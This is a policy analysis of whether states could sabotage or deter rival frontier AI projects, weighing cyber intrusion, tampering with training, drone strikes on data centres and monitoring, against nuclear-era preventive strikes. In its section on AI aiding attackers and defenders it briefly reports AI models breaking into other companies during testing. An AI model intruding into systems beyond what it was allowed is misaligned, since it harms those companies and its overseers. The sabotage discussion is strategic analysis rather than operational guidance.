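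Access, effect and delay determine the chance that an attack succeeds, *s*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting in, a 60% chance of then doing real damage, and a 30% chance that the damage delays the rival long enough to matter. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%. Whether the attacker is identified affects the cost of attacking, *c*. Recovery time affects delay, but the two can differ widely. A developer that moves its work to another site may lose a week even if the damaged building takes a year to repair.

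Small delays could add up if sabotage can be repeated. If an operation sets the leader back two months and the attacker can repeat it every six months, the leader advances at two-thirds of its normal speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, so China would catch up in about twenty months if it kept up its own pace. It probably couldn't, because it learns from American models and methods, and slowing the United States would therefore slow China too. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans closely. Repeated sabotage takes time to have a large effect, so it suits a patient competitor better than one that expects an intelligence explosion within months.

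There is one public benchmark for how much a delay hurts an AI project. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks to work on safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and called the delay significant given the competition among American companies. Smaller-scale research was to continue in the meantime, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A saboteur who stopped a training run for six weeks would presumably also leave much of the research going.

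### Theft, covert interference and supply

Theft is the best available test of whether saboteurs could get into an AI project, since a spy who can copy a model's weights already has deep access. Theft itself does not delay the project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) called security at Western labs "shockingly lax" but thought Chinese labs were probably much harder to infiltrate, partly because the Chinese state faces fewer limits on surveillance at home.

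Researchers at RAND proposed a five-level security scale in 2024. Level 1 should withstand attacks by amateurs, Level 3 attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders, Level 4 routine operations by leading intelligence services, and Level 5 top-priority operations by the most capable states. Only Levels 4 and 5 are very relevant to whether a great power could sabotage a rival's AI project.

Companies have been improving their security. Business Today reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive model weights, replaced some outside software with its own, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That figure could encourage both attackers and defenders, since it shows how many flaws there were to find and how many a determined company can fix. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows what states have already stolen or whether they still have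 access.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, doubts that covert tampering would be an effective way to slow or corrupt an AI project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers track a model's performance so closely during training that they would probably notice tampering, and could go back to a copy saved before it began. It also argues that attacks on hardware would probably miss much of the equipment, because it varies and belongs to different operators. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

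*Against racing to AGI* adds that states with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks, even in wartime. But the public record probably undercounts successful covert operations, because both victims and attackers have reasons to keep quiet about them.

Disrupting supply is the only category in which governments act openly. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, and MIRI treats them as the only visible measure of this kind so far. They take effect slowly because chips already installed keep working. Analysts dispute how far better algorithms can make up for missing chips. Information about how long a large project could keep working during a power outage is mostly in private engineering records, and any state plans to cause an outage are secret.

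### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The best recent evidence is for physical attack. On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states. On 1 March, unidentified objects started a fire at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, and the authorities cut the power. The next day Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain. According to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, a Reuters report published by Zawya, this was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre.

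Drones hit the Bahrain operation again a few weeks later, and the last reported strike came in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Fire, shock waves and water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage.

Amazon divides each region into at least three availability zones, physically separate clusters of data centres that can take over from one another. Christian (2026) reports in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, more than the system's designers had allowed for. Several large banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service, reported outages. Christian describes the disruption as global, but the customers he names are in the Gulf. That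 fits better with Kelvin Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *Iran’s revenge*, which found the effects localised and limited.

Amazon's repair estimates kept getting longer. It first expected to restore connections within several hours, and the next morning it expected recovery to take at least a day, 404 Media reported. By 2 March it was describing the recovery as "prolonged". On 30 April Amazon said that restoring the UAE region would take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In mid-September it announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region, or to data held only in one of the three UAE zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access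 at some Mideast data centers*.

Much of the work these buildings supported continued elsewhere. Amazon had advised customers to leave, and most of those in Bahrain did so before a second zone failed there in April. Customers whose governments forbid them to store data abroad could not legally move. Amazon's own loss was small compared with the $220 billion it had committed to infrastructure for 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

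The attacker of an AWS building in Bahrain was easy to identify. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack days after Iran had warned that it might target American companies, Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* reports. An Iranian news agency said the attack was meant to identify how data centres support the enemy's military. The American military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, found no public evidence on whether the strikes affected that computing.

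Drones can disable commercial data centres for more than six months, and early repair estimates are unreliable. It's less clear what this means for a frontier AI project.

A bank's computing has to be available every minute and often has to be located inside the country, so an outage hurts immediately. An AI developer can tolerate a pause if it has a saved copy of its half-trained model and somewhere else to continue. But a bank's software can run on almost any spare servers, whereas a large training run needs thousands of advanced chips working closely together, and few of those sit idle. Iran was also unusual because it was already at war and hit sites in small neighbouring states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. China or the United States would face a far higher cost, *c*, and probably stronger air defences. The strikes are therefore good evidence about the effect on a building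 and its recovery time, weaker evidence about access in a great power's homeland, and almost no evidence about delay to frontier research.

### What would make sabotage harder or easier

Surviving copies are probably the main limit on what sabotage can achieve. An attack on the computers that run a trained model does not destroy copies of its files stored elsewhere, or erase what the researchers know. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that algorithms and chips would keep improving during any period of mutual sabotage, until developers could surpass today's best models without giant data centres. On this view, sabotage can delay AI, and the delay may be valuable, but it cannot halt AI permanently.

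How long sabotage would delay a project depends partly on how concentrated its computing is, and the evidence on this has recently shifted. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that set new performance records. By a rough calculation, that takes little hardware. Nvidia's H100, a standard unit for counting AI chips, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a training run gets 40% of that, about 29,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days.

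Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of just under 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million worldwide. A training run of that size would need less than 1% of the three companies' total. If an attacker destroyed the cluster training the newest model, the developer could in principle repeat the run elsewhere by setting other work aside.

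There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, the very largest models may have needed more, according to a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Second, an intelligence explosion would need far more computing than any single training run, because the AI researchers run on chips. Anthropic already had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at once on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). An attacker who destroyed half of a project's chips might remove roughly half of its AI workforce.

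A chip shortage would prolong that loss. Tom's Hardware warned that shortages could slow Amazon's repairs, and replacing millions of chips would be much harder than refitting a few buildings. A government could instead requisition chips from other companies. If the three developers lost 2 million, replacing them would take about one in six of the remaining 12 million. But many of those are in other countries, and Google and Meta, which are also building frontier models, own a large share. Destroying 2 million chips would also require attacking a great many sites, which would be war rather than sabotage.

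Hardening a data centre protects it against missiles as well as intruders, but it is slow and expensive. The Times of Israel reports that, after the Iranian attacks, the UAE is considering dispersing a major AI project and building parts of it underground or to resist blasts. Ordinary data centres rely on guards, fences and cameras, which do not stop drones.

AI may help both attackers and defenders. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a well-funded project could set large numbers of AI systems to finding and fixing its own weaknesses, until even a great power would struggle to break in. But AI models have also broken into other companies during testing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is unknown whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The leading state has some advantage because it can use the best models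 on its own systems before anyone else has comparable ones. That would make covert sabotage harder as its lead grows, which is when its rival most wants to attempt it. But a developer also has to fix the weaknesses its AI systems find, at its suppliers as well as in its own offices, while an attacker may need only one weakness.

Public evidence suggests that a capable state could delay an AI project by some weeks. Delaying it by many months would probably take repeated successful sabotage or open force, and no method short of a general war seems likely to stop it permanently. Intelligence services may be able to correct these estimates.

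### MIRI's conditions for deterrence

If sabotage only delays, can the threat of it hold anyone back? *Refining MAIM* draws on general deterrence theory, including earlier work by Mazarr, to list seven conditions that any such threat must meet:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Its rival can monitor the red line.
3. The rival can communicate the red line clearly.
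4. The rival is believably able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival is believably willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state would gain by going ahead.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI thinks deterrence by sabotage fails mainly because of its red line. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, but that comes so late that little time separates acceptable use from a decisive advantage. A state can also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Drawing it earlier is difficult because AI abilities advance broadly. A model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do.

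Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could persuade a rival to accept inspections. MIRI thinks this argument is circular, because a state can't threaten to punish a rival for crossing a red line unless it can see the crossing, and it needs the inspections to see it. The state would have to threaten something else, such as other industries, and MIRI finds no precedent for that kind of blackmail.

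MIRI thinks sabotage can slow a project but not stop it, which also undermines the sixth condition. A state that expects either world dominance or subjugation will not give up because it may lose some months. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten wider punishment, including attacks unrelated to AI, which strategists generally consider less stable than making the project fail. Rivals' willingness to attack overtly is also doubtful, though they might demonstrate it through a series of small steps. MIRI is more hopeful about the seventh condition, since cautious leaders might drop a project that was likely to fail even if the gamble looked worthwhile on paper, though fear could also push them to continue.

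In April 2025, MIRI proposed earlier red lines that are easier to observe, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Anthropic's December figures count against the second. If a company can train a frontier model with a small fraction of its chips, a limit on large concentrations would have to be very low to catch the training. backslashN draws the same conclusion about international agreements that rely on counting chips, and suspects that unmonitored computing power may already be enough to be dangerous. Chip manufacture remains easier to monitor, but stopping it would mean giving up many ordinary uses of AI.

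### If covert methods fail

*Against racing to AGI* argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could deter rivals only with the threat of missiles, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". For example, if a rival had started hiding its work, a government might misidentify the data centre where the rival was training its most advanced system. It could then fire on the wrong building and start a nuclear crisis without delaying the rival's project.

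An open attack could happen even if covert methods fail only in some cases. One frightened state that lacks them might be enough, or one project that existing methods cannot damage sufficiently. In the threshold model, a state that loses its covert options will usually do nothing, because an open attack would have much worse consequences for it. The exception, which forecasters most need to get right, is a state that sees a very high chance of being dominated and may therefore attack openly.

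Deterrence also requires each side to know that the other takes the danger seriously. *Against racing to AGI* raises a concern from nuclear history, that someone always fails to get the message. A leading state that sees superintelligence as an ordinary commercial product may not realise that it is approaching another state's red line.

### Seeing the decisive step in time

Sabotage has to come before the leading state has something that can survive it, such as a finished superintelligence with copies in several places, so the trailing state must see that moment approaching. If, hypothetically, intelligence analysts need three months to be sure, leaders one month to decide and saboteurs two months to act, the warning must come at least six months ahead. Hendrycks expects automated research to take months to produce superintelligence, which might be just enough time. If the research took only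 three months, sabotage would come too late unless the government acted on earlier and poorer evidence.

Arnold argues in his essay that states may not be able to track progress well by watching what MAIM's proponents would have them watch, mainly computing power, chips and data centres. Progress also depends on new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data, which satellites cannot detect. His example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that appeared in January 2025 and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress may also come in bursts and may be spread over many laboratories. When he wrote, at least a dozen in the United States alone were developing frontier models.

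Increased spying creates problems because an agent who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its research, and the rival cannot tell which the agent came to do. A state that fears sabotage also has a strong incentive to understate its progress, perhaps with AI-written disinformation.

Arnold distinguishes false negatives, which miss a real breakthrough, from false positives, which mistake ordinary activity, such as buying chips for a national cloud service, for a bid for dominance. False positives are likely to be common even with good intelligence. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is close to the decisive step, and that an agency would raise the alarm in 80% of cases where the rival was close and 20% of cases where it was not. Out of 100 such situations, the agency would raise 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so a leader who heard an alarm should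 still think it more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. Better spying helps only if it reduces the false alarms, which become more numerous as the real danger becomes rarer.

This is why Kreps considers the ambiguous years before AGI so dangerous. Arnold describes how each side could suspect that the other will attack if it believes a breakthrough is near, and so be tempted to attack first. Even a war started on bad information seems less dangerous than waiting for better information and risking everything.

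A large speedup in a rival's AI progress can stay hidden for months. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in which a model learns from text, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before. Outsiders learned this nine months after the change, which is longer than China's estimated lag behind the United States.

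Anthropic followed in December with its own curve, which included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model was markedly better than the best one it had on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The Chinese outlet published its account within hours, so rivals learn of voluntary disclosures quickly. Outsiders who see only released models could easily miss the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Wildeford's observation that progress at the companies is visibly speeding up only when unreleased models are counted.

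Anthropic's statement also makes computing power, the measure rivals could collect most easily, a less reliable guide to a company's progress. Kaplan said Claude's training takes so little computing because algorithms have improved rapidly. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and that outsiders commonly overestimate the computing power behind Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports his view that capabilities could keep accelerating without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. A foreign agency that estimated a company's progress from its electricity use or chip purchases could be badly wrong in either direction. McCandlish still regards computing power as an important foundation of AI research, so a large build-up remains informative, but the absence of one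 is much less reassuring than it used to be.

Loss is a better guide in some ways, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting feedback. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. OpenAI's loss has improved much faster in 2026, but Radar Digital notes that measures of ability have not accelerated to match, and researchers do not agree on why.

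The share of research that AI does is the indicator closest to the red line itself, but it is ambiguous too. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development and, according to Infobae, takes some part in more than 90%, and a hostile analyst could cite either figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress with that of the company's human employees, who start by carrying out tasks that somebody else has specified, then design their own approach to a goal, and eventually decide which problems are worth working on. An AI system would probably reach the last stage gradually, and a foreign government would struggle to date it even with the company's own records.

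A legal rule could create a clearer signal. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If inspectors confirmed that companies obeyed, foreign governments would know that a new model could not speed up research straight away. But a saboteur would also know when to act. Whether the delay calmed a rival or tempted it to sabotage the project would depend on whether anyone had offered the rival a better option in the meantime.

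### What research could settle

Much of the uncertainty about *s* comes from engineering questions that companies could study without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The table lists the main unknowns and who could resolve them.

| Unknown | Who could settle it | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer's security would stop a great power | Both, in part | Independent auditors can rate the defences, but only intelligence services know what rivals can do and whether they are already inside |
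| How fast a developer would notice tampering and undo it | Open research | Developers can rehearse on their own systems and publish results in general terms |
| How much time a project would lose with a major site | Open research | Companies have data on spare capacity and chip deliveries, and the Gulf repairs offer a partial check |
| Whether developers can spread frontier training over distant sites | Open research | Experiments can measure the loss of speed |
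| How much computing an intelligence explosion needs | Open research, with company data | Tests can compare the value of more chips with the value of better ideas |
| Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more | Both, in part | Researchers can compare the two on test systems, but states keep their best tools secret |
| Which public signs best track a rival's progress | Open research | Analysts can check past signs against the data that companies have begun to publish |
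| How early a government would see the decisive step | Classified work | The answer depends on its spies and sensors |
| Whether a victim would identify a covert attacker | Classified work | Evidence of who did it usually comes from secret sources |
| What leaders' own services tell them about *s* | Classified work | Outsiders may have to wait decades for the archives |

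## What states did when a rival neared a decisive weapon

Since 1941, several governments have faced a comparable decision about whether to attack a rival before it finished developing nuclear weapons. Many of their files are now open, so historians can compare what advisers told leaders about the chances of success with what happened, which is not yet possible for AI.

### What raises the pressure to attack

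Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked when the race to AGI might tempt a state into preventive war. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a later version:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how effective the available methods of preventive attack would be
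- what those methods would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including the chance that it will make excessive demands once it is stronger

These variables fit the threshold model closely. Effectiveness is *s* and cost is *c*. The other two together determine *p* × *L*, because a large shift in power is dangerous only if the rival would exploit it.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. It falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind can then expect to catch up. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who writes the *Import AI* newsletter, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since leaders who take AGI seriously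 are also the ones most likely to attack.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds, surprisingly, that a state preserving its own monopoly on AGI is relatively more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. In the threshold model, this would make sense if the monopolist could use AGI to make its attack more effective and the retaliation weaker. The nuclear age offers a partial test, since the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and Israel is widely believed to have had one in the Middle East since the late 1960s.

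### Attacks that leaders rejected

The United States did not go to war to keep its nuclear monopoly. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first bomb the following month. A year later the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech.

Military planners had already given the president reasons to doubt that such a war would work. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic offensive against Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or seriously impair its army's ability to advance into western Europe. NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper by Truman's advisers, made a similar judgement and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

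President Eisenhower reopened the question of preventive war in 1953, when he asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering whether to bring on a war with the Soviet Union deliberately. Eisenhower rejected the idea, and by the end of the year official policy ruled out preventive war. By then, bombing a few plants would have achieved little, because the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and knew how to make more.

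In 1963, China did not yet have a bomb. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, President Kennedy's officials discussed destroying Chinese nuclear sites with tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs. Kennedy also had his envoy in Moscow ask Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department planning paper of April 1964 estimated that an attack would disable the facilities for four or five years at best, and concluded that a small Chinese arsenal did not justify the political damage and military risks of attacking. In September, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack.

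China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Seven weeks earlier, American intelligence analysts had predicted that the test would probably not come before the end of the year. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. An attack on the plutonium reactor they believed they had found might therefore have missed the facilities that made the bomb's fuel.

In the North Korean crisis of 1994, American officials thought a strike on the Yongbyon reactor would succeed. William Perry, the secretary of defence, later wrote that he had been highly confident of destroying it without spreading radiation. But the journalist Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* that commanders expected a war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. North Korea might also have already extracted enough plutonium for one or two bombs,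 and a strike on the reactor would not have destroyed that plutonium.

Perry later said that the administration had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". Instead, a visit to Pyongyang by former president Jimmy Carter opened the way to a deal, the Agreed Framework. The deal kept the reactor frozen until 2002, which was longer than planners in 1964 had expected bombing to delay China's program. North Korea also pursued uranium enrichment in secret, and tested a bomb in 2006.

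Fuhrmann describes several less familiar cases in which states considered an attack but did not carry it out. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities during the border crisis of 1969, when China already had a small arsenal. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Pakistan considered attacking Indian plants in return.

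Many of these governments looked for a partner. India wanted to attack with Israel, Moscow asked Washington to help destroy a South African plant, and Libya sought Iraqi and Soviet help against Israel's Dimona reactor. Most of these requests and plans failed. The requests are still useful to forecasters, because a government that asks for help has taken the option seriously and has told at least one outsider. Governments might seek partners less often when the target is AI, since a covert cyber operation needs no foreign airspace or bases.

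### Attacks that went ahead

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Iraq's nuclear efforts centred on this one reactor, which made it about as favourable a target as a nuclear programme can offer. Iranian aircraft had bombed it the previous September but caused only minor damage. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, said after the Israeli raid that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs". The heads of Mossad and of Israeli military intelligence had both opposed the raid.

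Israel's 1981 raid wrecked Iraq's Osirak reactor, but its effect on Iraq's progress towards a bomb is still disputed. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and international inspectors were monitoring it, which would have made it hard to divert to weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, working from Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed. It also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later.

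Her evidence from inside the programme is better than anything Begin had. It can't settle the matter, because without the strike Saddam might still have ordered a bomb later, with a working reactor to help him. But it shows why a high chance of destroying a target is a poor guide to *s*. Iraq's programme ended because of the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. In that war, American aircraft left some nuclear facilities untouched, partly because the United States did not know they existed.

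In 2007 Israel found a reactor under construction at al Kibar in Syria and asked the United States to bomb it. George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the air force could have destroyed it easily. American analysts had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for turning the reactor's fuel into a weapon. Bush expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack and declined. Israel, which agreed that the target was easy to destroy, bombed it in September. This was the most clearly successful of the attacks. Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate, few governments complained, and there is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor.

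The Stuxnet worm, which hit Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010, is the best-known case of covert sabotage. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that it was a joint American and Israeli operation, and that President Bush had started it when he saw few good options between accepting an Iranian bomb and going to war. Neither government has officially acknowledged it. The worm probably disabled about 1,000 centrifuges. Sanger reported that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years, but sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium had continued to grow. The sabotage did not end the wish to attack Iran by other means.

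### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The strikes on Iran are the most recent and best publicly documented case. Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Israel and the United States then bombed the programme, including Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Afterwards the agencies put the time at nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The strikes therefore added about six months to the estimate. Both estimates count from the day Iran decides to build a weapon, so the strikes may have delayed a bomb by longer if Iran did not then make that decision.

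In the first weeks, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leaked preliminary assessment put the delay at a few months, the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years, and President Trump said the sites had been obliterated.

Trump launched the war of February 2026 partly to stop an Iranian bomb, but two months later the estimated time Iran would need to build one was still a year. Most of the war's strikes had hit conventional military targets, although Israel also bombed a uranium-processing facility in March. The main obstacle to stopping a bomb was Iran's stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thought about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan but could not verify this. According to i24NEWS's *Iran's nuclear timeline remains one year despite US-Israeli air campaign*, American officials were reportedly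 considering ground raids to seize it. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it were processed further.

The bombing also made the programme harder to monitor. A year after the first strikes, Iran still had not told the IAEA what happened to the bombed sites or the uranium stored there, Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*. A decision to strike again would therefore be based on worse information than the first decision was. Trump has nonetheless repeatedly threatened to bomb another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

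Iran's retaliation was expensive this time. It choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supplies, and hit targets in the Gulf that included Amazon's data centres. More than a decade earlier, Fuhrmann had listed closure of the strait among the consequences that might deter an American attack. The danger was well known, but it did not deter this attack.

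### Comparing the cases

The table applies Burdette and Demelash's variables to the seven cases. It leaves out the expectation of conflict, which was high in nearly all of them and so does little to explain the differences.

| Case | Shift in power that leaders feared | Expected effect of an attack | Expected cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1949–54 | Very large | Poor, since bombing would not force a surrender | A general war | No |
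| United States and China, 1963–64 | Large, though officials disagreed | A delay of four or five years at best | Political isolation and a possible war | No |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Moderate | Good against the reactor, poor against plutonium already extracted | Hundreds of thousands of casualties | No |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | A threat to Israel's survival, in Begin's view | Good against the reactor | Condemnation and limited retaliation | Yes |
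| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Large | Good | Limited retaliation | Yes |
| Stuxnet and Iran, about 2009–10 | Large | Uncertain | Low while the operation stayed secret | Yes |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025–26 | A threat to Israel's survival, in its leaders' view | Partial | Missile attacks and disruption to oil supplies | Yes |

These ratings were made with hindsight, so the pattern looks neater than it did at the time. Still, the harm a state expected to suffer is a better guide to whether it attacked than the effect it expected the attack to have. American planners thought they could destroy the Yongbyon reactor but held back, while the attacks on Iran went ahead with only a partial chance of ending the programme.

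The record partly supports Burdette and Demelash's view about monopolies. Israel attacked three times to remain the only nuclear power in its region, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its global monopoly. The United States may have held back because the Soviet army could have overrun its allies in Europe, whereas Iraq and Syria could do only limited harm to Israel.

### A larger dataset

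Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a state without nuclear weapons. Using statistical analysis, they found that such cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two states had divergent foreign policy interests.

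*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* estimates a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. FORRT's replication catalogue records that a later team got the same figures from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the interpretation. If the coefficient comes from a logistic regression, past violence multiplies the odds of an attack or a serious plan to attack by about 17, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4 to 124. The data therefore show fairly clearly that past violence matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

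Fuhrmann and Kreps seem to contradict the table. They found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation deters states from attacking, and that states will accept serious consequences if they feel sufficiently threatened. The design of their dataset may partly explain the difference. It groups attacks with serious plans to attack, so a plan that leaders dropped because of the likely consequences can still count as evidence of pressure to attack. It also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, which leaves out nuclear retaliation by the target. The 2026 war with Iran fits their finding well, but the finding doesn't cover the decisions of the 1950s.

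Taken literally, their results imply that the United States is more likely to attack a Chinese AI project than China is to attack an American one. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic one. China is autocratic, fought the United States in Korea and disagrees with it on many issues. But the model would also have flagged China as a likely target in 1964, when the United States considered an attack and decided against it.

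### What leaders knew when they decided

States have rarely attacked others that could retaliate heavily. In Fuhrmann's survey, the only actual attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme came in 1991, when Iraq, already at war, fired Scud missiles at Dimona and missed by a wide margin. The Soviet Union and the United States each considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival but did not do so.

Leaders often relied on estimates that understated or overstated a rival's progress. American agencies expected the Soviet bomb four years later than it came, and the Chinese bomb some months later than it came. During the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian heavy-water plant because they feared a German bomb, and learned afterwards that Germany had not been close to building one. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop a nuclear programme that American investigators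 later found had ended in 1991.

The delay from an attack is also hard to estimate because it depends on how the other government reacts. An engineer can estimate how long it takes to replace a reactor, but nobody in 1981 could calculate whether Saddam would commit more scientists to a secret programme. An attack on an AI project might likewise persuade a government to take over its companies and spend far more on research. The attack could then delay the project by less than the physical damage suggests, or even speed it up.

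These errors matter less for forecasting what a government will do than for judging whether it should, because leaders act on the estimates they have. But Begin attacked against the advice of his intelligence chiefs, and Bush decided against bombing although he thought it would succeed, so even a leaked intelligence assessment would not have been enough to predict either decision.

### How far the analogy holds

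Nuclear weapons programmes belong to states, but private companies build most frontier AI, so an attacker might misjudge who controls a rival's project. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders may doubt that Washington could effectively control an AGI built by an American laboratory, which would make an American lead less alarming to them. He describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled, so private ownership there may reassure American leaders less.

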